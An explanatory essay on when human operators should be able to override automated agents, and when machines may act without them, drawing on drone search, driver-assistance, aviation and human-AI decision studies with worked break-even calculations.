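Sometimes the operator has information that the agent lacks, as when a neighbour phones to say a family is in the attic. To identify such gaps before using the drones, the fire service can rehearse a search and note what the operators learn that never reaches the drones. It should then check whether the extra information improves the operators' decisions, because often it doesn't.

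US bail judges decide whom to release before trial, with advice from an algorithm that predicts which defendants will miss court or be arrested again. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared the rate of such misconduct among the people each judge released with the rate if the algorithm had chosen the same share of defendants to release. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by tossing a coin.

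The two groups used the algorithm's information in much the same way, so Angelova and colleagues looked at what else the judges knew. They built a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from only the information available to the first. The better judges outperformed these predictions of their own decisions, which suggests that they used helpful information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges did worse than the predictions, so whatever they added was mostly noise. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A fire service with enough rehearsal data could run the same test on its operators.

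Goals can also change during the task. Halfway through the flood, the officer in charge may decide that schools come first. A drone that keeps to its old route is still doing its old job correctly, so no accuracy test will reveal a problem. Designers can find this limit by listing what commanders might change and comparing the list with what the agent accepts as input. Hobbs and colleagues had hoped to let operators reweight a satellite's goals during a mission, but the method was not mature enough to include in the interface. Operators could instead choose a pretrained controller that favoured a goal such as saving fuel, adjust its safety limits, or override it with scripted commands.

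Finally, an agent's confidence scores may not match its accuracy. If a drone attaches "95% sure" to 200 test marks and 170 of them are right, its accuracy at that score is 85%. Testers can find this gap by grouping decisions by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are correct. They should repeat the count for each roof type and light level, since scores that are accurate in daylight may not be at night. Overconfidence is a particular problem when the operator checks only doubtful marks, because wrong marks with high scores go unchecked.

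### Agents that detect their own limits

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways human oversight can reduce harm. In handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person has to spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, the person has to override bad outputs and keep good ones well enough that the pair does better than either would alone.

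If a drone marks every building with equal confidence, its operator has to look for errors across the whole town. If it can flag the buildings whose roofs it reads poorly, much of the operator's job becomes taking over those decisions, which mainly requires knowing enough about each flagged building. Because errors are more common among the flagged marks, the unflagged ones are more reliable than the marks as a whole, and an operator who overrules one of them is more likely to be wrong. The remaining danger is an error the drone fails to flag, because the operator now has less reason to look for it.

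### The break-even condition

Whether override pays depends on five quantities:

- **p**, the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong
- **h**, the share of those errors that the operator catches and overrules
- **f**, the share of the agent's correct decisions that the operator wrongly overrules
- **Cm**, the cost of a missed override
- **Cw**, the cost of a wrong override.

If nobody can overrule the agent, the average cost per decision is p·Cm. With an operator, the errors that slip through cost p·(1−h)·Cm and the wrong overrides add (1−p)·f·Cw. Override helps when the second total is smaller than the first:

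p·(1−h)·Cm + (1−p)·f·Cw < p·Cm

Subtracting the errors that slip through from both sides leaves the break-even condition:

**p·h·Cm > (1−p)·f·Cw**

The left side is the harm the operator prevents, and the right side is the harm the operator adds. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a more general criterion of this type for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses the misses and false alarms of both, the benefits and harms of their decisions, and how common failures are.

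Suppose the drones mark 1,000 buildings as clear and 5% of the marks are wrong because someone is still inside. The operator catches 70% of the wrong marks and wrongly overrules 10% of the right ones. The operator therefore catches 35 of the 50 wrong marks and misses 15, but also overrules 95 of the 950 right marks. The team ends up with 110 errors (11%), whereas the drones alone would have made 50 (5%).

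The operator is seven times as likely to overrule a wrong mark as a right one. But right marks outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest rate of wrong overrides leads to more needless second searches than rescues. The overrides here led to 95 needless searches and 35 rescues, so they are worthwhile only if missing a survivor is more than about 2.7 times as bad as searching needlessly (95 ÷ 35).

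The same operator is worth more or less depending on the drones:

| Drones' error rate | Team's error rate with the operator | Override pays if a missed survivor costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 0.6 needless searches |
| 5% | 11% | 2.7 needless searches |
| 1% | 10.2% | 14 needless searches |

If both mistakes are equally harmful, this operator reduces harm only when the drones are wrong more than one time in eight. A useful override can therefore become harmful when the supplier improves the drones, even if nobody changes the override.

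A life is worth more than 2.7 short flights, but the fire service still has to consider what the drones would otherwise be doing. At four minutes each, 95 needless searches take 380 minutes, or about 48 minutes of flying for each of the eight drones. Early in the flood, that time delays the first search of other buildings, where people may be drowning. Once every building has been searched once, a second search uses up little more than battery charge.

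The calculation also assumes that overriding an error always corrects it and that reviewing a mark uses no resources. If the second search finds the person only 80% of the time, the break-even ratio rises from 2.7 to 3.4. If instead reviewing each mark uses a twentieth of the resources of a second search, the ratio rises from 2.7 to 4.1. With both corrections, it is 5.2. The operator's catch rate will also fall when time is short.

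### Choosing what to review and when to overrule

The fire service can improve these numbers with the same operator, for example by showing the operator only the quarter of marks that the drones rate as doubtful. Suppose that these 250 marks contain 40 of the 50 errors, and that the operator judges them as accurately as any others. The operator then catches 28 errors and wrongly overrules 21 correct marks.

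Another way is to require stronger evidence before overriding. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the relevant mathematics, which comes from signal detection theory. The theory treats the ability to tell signal from noise and the readiness to respond as separate quantities. An operator who overrides more readily catches more errors but also makes more wrong overrides, so nobody can choose h and f independently. If signal and noise follow bell curves of equal width, as the theory usually assumes, an operator who catches 70% of errors and overrides 10% of the automation's correct decisions could cut that 10% to 2% by requiring stronger evidence, but would then catch only 40% of errors.

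| Arrangement, per 1,000 marks | Errors caught | Wrong overrides | Errors in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Operator reviews every mark | 35 | 95 | 110 |
| Operator reviews the doubtful quarter | 28 | 21 | 43 |
| Operator reviews every mark but overrules only on strong evidence | 20 | 19 | 49 |

Reviewing only the doubtful marks gives the fewest errors, but it misses 22 survivors, compared with 15 under a full review. Extending the review to the other 750 marks would find those seven survivors but add 74 needless searches, so it is worth doing if missing a survivor is more than about 10.6 times as bad as a needless search. These estimates assume that the drones' confidence scores are informative. If the doubtful quarter of the marks contained only a quarter of the errors, reviewing it would be no more efficient than reviewing a random quarter.

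The best threshold for overruling depends on the same quantities. The operator should overrule when the evidence is more than (1−p)/p × Cw/Cm times as likely to appear over an occupied building as over an empty one. With a 5% error rate, the threshold is 19 if a missed survivor and a needless search are equally bad, and 0.19 if missing a survivor is 100 times as bad. In the second case, the operator should send a drone back even when the evidence somewhat favours an empty building, so frequent wrong overrides can be sensible.

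### Novice and experienced operators supervising a robot

The worked example describes the operator with a fixed pair of rates, but operators differ. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (January 2026) tested how much expertise matters. They recruited 27 staff and PhD students from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University. They classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and five as experienced, based on the participants' own accounts of their background.

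Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four unknown tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel, by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The robot's movements were recordings, so everyone saw exactly the same behaviour up to the moment they stepped in. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered. They had built a failure into every tunnel:

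1. The robot passes an intersection and gets stuck in a narrow tunnel.
2. It hesitates at an intersection, makes a U-turn and gets stuck at a dead end.
3. After a U-turn and an intersection, it fails to enter an unexplored tunnel.
4. It struggles on a slope, tries again and gets stuck near an obstacle.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, usually when the robot stalled or came close to a wall. The other two groups gave the robot more time to recover. Experienced operators also pointed the robot away from the trouble, whereas novices and intermediates sent it into the narrow passage in the first tunnel.

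The robot covered significantly more ground after experienced and intermediate operators intervened than it did alone. Novices' interventions made no significant difference (p-value 0.13), and some reduced the area covered. Yet among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices gave themselves 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates 4.2, so an operator's confidence is a poor guide to who should hold the override.

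In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected that choice. Most of the others had presumably interrupted the robot while it was doing well, which amounts to a wrong override.

Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help, and the preference was strongest among novices. Experienced operators were more willing to step in unasked. A robot that can ask at the right moment would spare novices from deciding when to intervene, which was the judgement they made worst.

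The experiment is small, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that having only five experienced operators and one intervention per tunnel seriously limits it. The statistics also appear to treat all 108 trials as independent, although each person contributed four, so the significant differences are probably less certain than they look. With only 11 novices, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it does not show that novices are useless. Their gain was still strikingly small, given that the researchers had guaranteed that the robot would eventually need help.

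Results with real robots are more favourable to experts. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, ran twelve half-hour search missions in which ground robots looked for helmets, ropes and mannequins. In half the missions an operator could redirect the robots, and these teams found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 of 96 when the robots worked without an operator. In one pair of missions, the operator helped the robots through a narrow gap that they had failed to get through on their own.

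Only two operators took part, each with about 100 earlier runs, so this is close to a best case. Even they took longer to look at a detection when they were also directing robots, averaging 1 minute 43 seconds instead of 1 minute 8 seconds. Operators also contributed to finding the 81 objects. The detectors raised so many false alarms in unfamiliar surroundings that an operator had to confirm every find in both conditions, and an error rate that high makes human review easy to justify.

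### What hundreds of experiments found

Single experiments can't show whether people usually improve on a machine's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results bear directly on final authority. The paper measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

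People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The losses came from cases where the AI was the stronger partner (−0.54). Where the human was stronger, the combination beat both (0.46). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the split:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
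| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the break-even condition, since someone who can barely spot a fake review has little basis for telling when the AI is wrong.

Most of those systems predate today's generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the human checks on their work were small.

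In the newer studies, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The comparison doesn't establish that dividing the work caused the better results, but it is a reason to have the search operator take phone reports and set priorities while the drones analyze images of roofs, instead of having both judge the same images.

Showing people how reliable a machine is does not seem to be enough to prevent mistaken overrides. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judging whether others were lying reached 76% accuracy with advice from a model that scored 90%, even though they had information about its accuracy and confidence. This fits Green's doubts about human overseers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

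An important limitation of all these averages is that an accuracy score counts a wrong override and a missed override as equally bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. Its figures imply, very roughly, that people with the final say corrected 45% of the AI's errors and changed 18% of its correct answers to wrong ones. In every 100 cases, that is about 10 errors removed and 14 added, so override lowered accuracy. It would still have been worthwhile wherever missing an AI error did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as overriding a correct answer.

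Berger and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which one person judges each case without seeing the AI's answer, and a second person breaks the tie if the first disagrees with the AI. Accuracy rose in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall, though between 22% and 49% of cases needed the second person. Accuracy rose because more of the AI's correct answers were kept, but the tiebreakers also let more of its errors through. By the same rough arithmetic, there were eight fewer wrong overrides and nearly three more missed overrides per 100 cases. If the drones' marks behaved similarly, the fire service should prefer the tiebreaker only if a missed survivor does less harm than about three needless searches. If a missed survivor does more harm than that, the fire service would do better with the less accurate arrangement, in which one operator sees the drone's mark and can overrule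 it.

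## Deciding when the machine may act without the operator

The comparisons so far assume that the operator has time to judge the agent's decision. Suppose a rescue helicopter crosses a search drone's path while the operator is studying another drone's camera feed. The drone can warn the operator and hold its course until someone answers, or it can move aside without waiting. The operator may also cause the danger, for example by taking over a drone and steering it towards the helicopter.

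Inagaki and Sheridan argue that "the human must have final authority" is true only in some contexts. People overlook dangers, misread them or fail to foresee what comes next, and even someone who understands a danger may have no time to respond. In such cases, a machine that detects the danger should sometimes take authority from the person without asking.

Letting the machine act without the operator contradicts Billings's principle that the human must be in command. It is also hard to reconcile with the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan therefore support their argument with calculations for two kinds of mistake on the road.

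### A driver who fails to brake

The car ahead slows sharply and the driver behind does not brake. An onboard computer has to recognise that the traffic is unsafe and that the driver is doing nothing about it. It can then either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. If the two judgements fail independently of each other, the chance of preventing an accident is:

- with a warning: **d × n × r**
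- with automatic braking: **d × n**

Here d is the probability that the computer recognises an unsafe situation, n is the probability that it recognises the driver's inaction, and r is the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning.

If d is 0.95, n is 0.98 and r is 0.70 (invented values), a warning prevents the accident with probability 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.65, and automatic braking prevents it with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93. Since r cannot be more than 1, a warning can never do better than automatic braking on this measure.

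The computer can also intervene when it shouldn't. If the driver is already braking and the computer fails to detect this, it adds a redundant warning or some extra braking. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare because a car can easily sense its own brake pedal. The more serious error is to classify safe traffic as unsafe. If *a* is the probability of that error, the chance of a wrong intervention while the driver is rightly not braking is *a* × *n*. This chance is the same for both kinds of support, but a false warning is mostly annoying, while sudden braking on a clear road may cause a rear-end collision.

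### Why a 2% false-alarm rate matters

These formulas leave out how often traffic is unsafe. Dangerous situations are rare on most roads, so false alarms can add up, just as wrong overrides of the drones' marks can.

Suppose a fleet of cars meets 10,000 situations in which the driver is not braking, and 10 of them are unsafe. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the computer intervenes wrongly in about 196 of the 9,990 safe ones (9,990 × 0.02 × 0.98).

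| Support | Accidents prevented, out of 10 | Wrong interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 6.5 | 196 false warnings |
| Automatic braking | 9.3 | 196 false brakings |

Automatic braking prevents 2.8 more accidents but turns 196 false warnings into false brakings, or about 70 for each extra accident prevented. It is therefore better only if an accident does more than 70 times as much harm as a false braking adds over a false warning. That may well be true when the false braking is a gentle slowdown on an empty road, but not when it is an emergency stop in front of a lorry.

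A computer can reduce false alarms by collecting more information and deciding at the last possible moment. As Inagaki and Sheridan point out, this hurts a warning more than an automatic action, because the driver needs some of the remaining time to react. A system that acts on its own can therefore decide later and be much more selective. Suppose waiting cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.2% but also cuts the driver's chance of responding to 0.30. If the brakes still have enough room to work, automatic braking then prevents 6.5 more accidents than a warning would, but causes about 20 false brakings, or about three for each extra accident prevented.

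### A driver who makes a dangerous lane change

In Inagaki and Sheridan's other example, the driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer first has to detect what the driver intends, perhaps from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check whether the move is safe. It can respond in three ways:

- A **warning** tells the driver not to change lanes.
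- **Soft protection** resists the driver, for instance by making the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can override it by pushing harder.
- **Hard protection** ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot override it.

The probability of preventing the accident is the probability of detecting the intended lane change, times the probability of recognising the danger, times the probability that the driver gives up the attempt. Under hard protection the last probability is effectively 1, because the driver has no choice. The probability of wrongly opposing a safe lane change is the probability of detecting the attempt times the false-alarm rate. This probability is the same for all three types of protection, but the consequences differ.

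The table uses invented probabilities of 0.90 that the computer detects the attempt and 0.95 that it recognises the danger. The driver abandons the lane change 70% of the time after a warning and 80% of the time when the wheel stiffens. The false-alarm rate is again 2% of detected attempts, so the computer wrongly opposes 18 of every 1,000 safe lane changes.

| Support | Chance of preventing the accident | Effect on the 18 safe lane changes |
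|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.60 | The driver hears a needless alarm |
| Soft protection | 0.68 | The driver has to push harder |
| Hard protection | 0.86 | The driver cannot change lanes |

Reducing those 18 is difficult. Inagaki and Sheridan note that engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and that no single threshold suits every driver's skill and sense of risk. The computer may also wrongly predict a lane change, because it has to infer the driver's intention early. In that case a needless warning is annoying, but a silent block may go unnoticed, since drivers feel it only if they turn the wheel.

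Hard protection prevents the most accidents in this model because the model includes only one danger. *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できるか* (Inagaki, 2018), a Japanese article on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, describes a case in which a petrol tanker directly ahead brakes suddenly. If braking cannot prevent a collision, swerving may be the driver's best option even with another car coming up behind, but hard protection would keep the driver in line with the tanker.

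Soft protection leaves the driver with final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan favour this arrangement, in which the machine can take authority on its own initiative and the human can take it back. Inagaki (2011) reports in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* that Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project adopted a similar rule for driver assistance, under which drivers should be able to intervene and override a system in action. However, drivers can also override a correct intervention. In a simulator study, *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) found that drivers' mistaken reasoning could make soft protection less effective.

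### Drivers accepted automatic braking but not blocked steering

Inagaki and Sheridan report that drivers in simulator experiments readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, which prevented them from changing lanes. They suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

*Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) reports data from one such comparison. Ten students drove on a simulated motorway while answering a mental arithmetic question every three seconds, which made it harder to keep track of the traffic. In one scenario, a lane closure forced them to change lanes while a fast car was in their blind spot. In another, a car cut in ahead of them and braked hard. Each driver faced each scenario twice under each kind of support.

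| Support | Crashes in 20 lane changes | Crashes in 20 braking emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 7 |
| Warning | 1 | 2 |
| Automatic action | 3 | 0 |

In the lane-change scenario, the automatic action was hard protection, which drivers rated as significantly less acceptable than a warning (p = 0.018) but about equally effective. In the other scenario, the automatic action was emergency braking, and drivers' ratings of it did not differ significantly from their ratings of warnings.

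The drivers crashed at least as often with blocked steering as with a warning, so their dislike of it may have been reasonable. According to the formulas, hard protection by a computer that makes no errors should prevent every such crash. Three crashes happened anyway, so it also matters whether the machine always carries out its intervention properly, as the formulas assume. The experiment is far too small to show that warnings are safer. All ten drivers also drove without support first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

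Surprise may also have contributed to the poor ratings, because a blocked wheel suddenly stops responding. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, found that drivers accepted a system that took over on its own as long as it could not surprise them. A designer should therefore try announcing the intervention clearly before concluding that operators will never accept it.

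Regulators have already accepted some automatic interventions. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires the system to carry out an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre* (Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka, 2024) notes this requirement and examines what drivers think when the car cancels their attempt to steer during such a manoeuvre.

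### When a veto uses up the available time

A veto may look like a safe compromise between a warning and automatic action. With a veto, the car warns the driver, waits two seconds, and brakes only if the driver hasn't responded. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, tested this in a computer simulation. One car follows another at 100 km/h, using adaptive cruise control to keep its distance automatically. The car in front then brakes harder than the cruise control can normally match.

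The simulated drivers start alert and become less alert after a run of uneventful slowdowns. A somewhat close approach makes them more alert. Alert drivers brake about 1.5 seconds after a warning, complacent ones take about three seconds, and the least alert never respond. The table gives the number of crashes in 5,000 emergencies for drivers who relax quickly and have had a close approach in 10% of earlier slowdowns.

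| Arrangement | Crashes from 80 m apart | Crashes from 50 m apart |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| Warning, then braking after two seconds without a response | 0 | 1,280 |
| Warning and braking at the same moment | 0 | 0 |

At 80 metres, the car has time to wait two seconds for the driver's veto. At 50 metres, the veto is almost as bad as a warning alone, because the wait uses up time the car needs for braking. A shorter wait would leave more time for braking but might leave the driver too little time to understand the warning. Inagaki and colleagues place a system that brakes and announces it at the same time at level 6.5 on the ten-level scale, between one that allows a veto and one that acts first and informs the operator afterwards. The announcement is meant to prevent surprise, since it comes too late to ask for permission.

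The simulation has no false alarms and its braking always works, so the zeros hold only under those assumptions. At 50 metres, the warning-only arrangement led to 19 crashes with drivers who relaxed more slowly, compared with 1,280 under the veto with drivers who relaxed quickly. Adding a veto could therefore make driving more dangerous if drivers relax sooner because they know the car will brake for them.

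According to Inagaki, manufacturers at the time limited emergency braking to reducing crash damage, partly because Japanese regulators feared that drivers would stop watching the road if the system could prevent crashes altogether. He argued that few drivers would rely on it in this way. Emergency braking activates rarely and for only a few seconds, so a driver who depends on it gains almost no free time and risks death if it fails. A driver who relies on cruise control, by contrast, can relax for an hour.

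Warnings also encourage drivers to rely on them and pay less attention to the road, even when the driver is formally in charge of the brakes. In a driving-simulator experiment by Inagaki and colleagues, 20 students took an average of 1.6 seconds to brake before they had an alert system and 1.3 seconds after they got used to it. When the alert failed to sound, they took 2.6 seconds.

### Who should decide to abort a takeoff

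Authority can also shift between the operator and the machine within a single task. For example, an engine failure alert may come on while an airliner is accelerating down the runway. The crew must stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed, called V1. Once it has reached V1, they must continue the takeoff because there may not be enough runway left to stop. They have only a second or two to recognise the alert, work out what it means and begin to act.

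Inagaki used a mathematical model, published in 2000, to show that neither the pilot nor the automation should always decide whether to abort a takeoff after an engine-failure alert. The alert may be false, and the pilot may judge it correctly, judge it wrongly or hesitate. The model compares the average loss from three mistakes: taking off with a failed engine and having to make an emergency landing, stopping for no reason, and trying to stop too late and running off the end of the runway.

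| When the alert comes | Who has the smaller average loss |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Near V1, when a prompt pilot can still begin to stop in time | It depends on the circumstances |
| So near V1 that only the automation can begin to stop in time | It depends on the circumstances |
| Too late for either to begin stopping before V1 | The automation |

At low speed, a pilot who makes an error or responds slowly can usually still stop, and may recognise that the alert is false. Close to V1, even a brief hesitation can turn a safe takeoff into an overrun. In this model, a hesitant pilot who distrusts the alert and continues does at least as well on average as one who trusts it and stops.

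The model also gives a reason to improve the display before transferring authority. An "Engine failure" message means the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue it after V1, so the pilot has to interpret the message under severe time pressure. If the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead, the pilot and the automation would have equal average losses in the latest phase of the model. But when Inagaki and two colleagues tried this in a flight simulator in 1999, some pilots with full authority still overran the runway, while there were no overruns when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff.

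The model is good evidence that who should hold authority can change within seconds, but its exact boundaries depend on the assumed error rates and costs. Changing who holds authority also creates a new risk, because the automation may be operating in a different phase from the one the pilot believes they are in.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board, according to the German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004). Both aircraft carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). Two TCAS units coordinate their advice so that one crew climbs and the other descends, but the pilots have to fly the manoeuvres.

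An air traffic controller noticed late that a Tupolev and a 757 were in conflict and told the Tupolev crew to descend. As they began to do so, the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued a command for them to climb and for the 757 crew to descend. The 757 crew obeyed. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, reported that the controller repeated the instruction to the Tupolev seven seconds later, which may have confirmed its crew's decision to continue down. TCAS issued a command to increase the climb 28 seconds after its first command, and the aircraft collided eight seconds later.

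The Tupolev crew wrongly used their final authority to overrule TCAS advice that would have separated the two aircraft. The collision would probably not have happened if both autopilots had followed TCAS automatically. The override was more dangerous because TCAS had coordinated its advice to the two crews, and the 757 crew was descending on the assumption that the Tupolev would climb.

But the case supports Inagaki and Sheridan less clearly than it first appears. The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds between the first command to climb and the collision, so they were not simply too slow. A person and a machine had given them conflicting orders, and the rules did not clearly settle which to obey. The BFU report, quoted by FlightGlobal, treats clear instructions for crews as "an essential prerequisite" of TCAS, whose design allows crews only to follow its commands. According to FlightGlobal's *Only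 the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the procedures differently.

A clear rule could therefore have prevented the accident without transferring control to the machine. The International Civil Aviation Organization later explicitly required pilots to follow a TCAS command even if it contradicts a controller. Airbus went further and developed an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre, though the pilot can still disconnect it. The rule works if crews remember and obey it under pressure, while the autopilot mode also works when a crew is slow to respond.

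### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

The 737 MAX accidents show what can happen when a machine acts on its own using bad information. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft's angle to the airflow was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

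False readings activated MCAS soon after takeoff on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control column, but it could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report (2019), the Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did not hold it off for long.

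In principle, the pilots had final authority because they could switch off the electric motor that MCAS used. A different crew had done so on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the crew on the accident flight had to diagnose the problem from its symptoms while several other alerts went off. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor but could not turn the backup wheel by hand at high speed. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS acted again.

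The false-alarm rate in the formulas was a poor guide to the danger. A rate of 2% suggests scattered mistakes, but a broken sensor can give the same wrong answer every time the computer reads it. MCAS was nominally close to soft protection because pilots could oppose it, but they gained only a few seconds each time they did. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's safety assessment had tested pilots' responses to unintended MCAS activation without simulating the sensor failure and the alerts that would come with it.

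The corrected software compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree substantially. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. The software can still act before the pilots do, but these three changes limit the harm it can do if it is wrong.

An earlier crash shows that a machine can cause this kind of conflict without a faulty sensor. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes how an Airbus pilot at Nagoya in 1994 accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to land without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot treated his downward push as a disturbance and raised the nose more strongly the harder he pushed, until the aircraft stalled. It was carrying out its instructions correctly but could not detect that the pilot had a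 different goal.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the strongest case for letting a machine act first. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose track of their height, concentrate on a target, or black out in a hard turn. A warning cannot prevent the crash if the pilot is unconscious.

In the version Inagaki described in 2005, the computer first told the pilot to pull up and took control only if the pilot did not respond. The Air Force began installing the system in its F-16s in 2014, and it works as follows:

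1. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain.
2. It also predicts the path of an automatic escape manoeuvre.
3. When the escape manoeuvre would only just clear the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.
4. When the aircraft is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls an aircraft up, the pilot can override it by holding down a paddle switch on the control stick, for example if the map or the prediction is wrong. In a cockpit recording released in 2016, a student pilot blacked out and dived towards the ground. His instructor called on him by radio to recover, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up.

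The system's developers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. Acting at the last moment keeps the system from impeding pilots who fly low on purpose, because they normally turn away before it needs to act. Waiting also largely avoids the conflicting goals that contributed to the Nagoya crash, since hardly any pilot intends to hit the ground. This design gives pilots little reason to resent the system, though that doesn't mean they trust it.

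Amy Pritchett, quoted in Aerospace America, criticises a model of autonomy that "grabs the controls" and leaves people as passive overseers. Her criticism applies much better to a machine that runs the whole flight than to one like Auto GCAS, which acts for a few seconds, gives control back, and leaves the pilot to do all the ordinary flying.

### A rule for choosing

These cases suggest four tests for an agent that might act without its operator.

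1. **Who knows the goal?** Ask whether the operator could have a good reason for what the agent would prevent. If so, the agent may warn or resist, but should not block the operator. If no reasonable operator would want the outcome, the agent may act.
2. **How much time is there?** Compare the time before harm becomes unavoidable with the time the operator needs to notice, decide and act, plus the time the agent needs to carry out its own action. If both fit, use consent or a veto. If they don't, the agent should act and announce it at the same moment.
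3. **How good is the sensing?** Estimate how many wrong interventions the agent would make for each extra accident it prevents, using realistic numbers of safe situations. Include sensor failures that persist, and don't let a single sensor trigger a dangerous action.
4. **Can the operator undo it?** Prefer actions that are brief, limited and easy to reverse. If the action is irreversible and waiting is safe, the agent should wait.

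The time an operator has to respond varies widely between systems. Inagaki notes that a TCAS command comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and that pilots should respond within five seconds. A terrain warning comes 20 to 30 seconds ahead, while a car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact. A rule that works for trained pilots with half a minute can therefore fail for ordinary drivers.

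If the tests conflict, the operator can sometimes decide in advance. In 1995, a Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after its pilot responded to a terrain warning with full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft. Inagaki argued that automation could have retracted them, because it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at once. He proposed allowing such life-saving actions without a direct command if the operator had approved them beforehand, in which case the machine would be completing what the pilot was trying to do.

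The fire service could apply the tests to its drones in this way:

| Situation | What the drone may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A helicopter closes in while the operator is busy | Move aside at once and tell the operator | There is no time to ask, and the drone can easily return |
| The operator steers a drone into a helicopter's path | Block movement towards the helicopter, if two independent sensors agree on its position | No reasonable operator wants the collision |
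| The operator steers a drone close to people on a roof | Slow down and require a firmer command to continue | The operator may be trying to deliver medicine |

The operator should also be able to cancel the first of these actions, and the cancellation has to last. If the "helicopter" turns out to be a flock of gulls, the drone should not swerve away from the same gulls again five seconds later.

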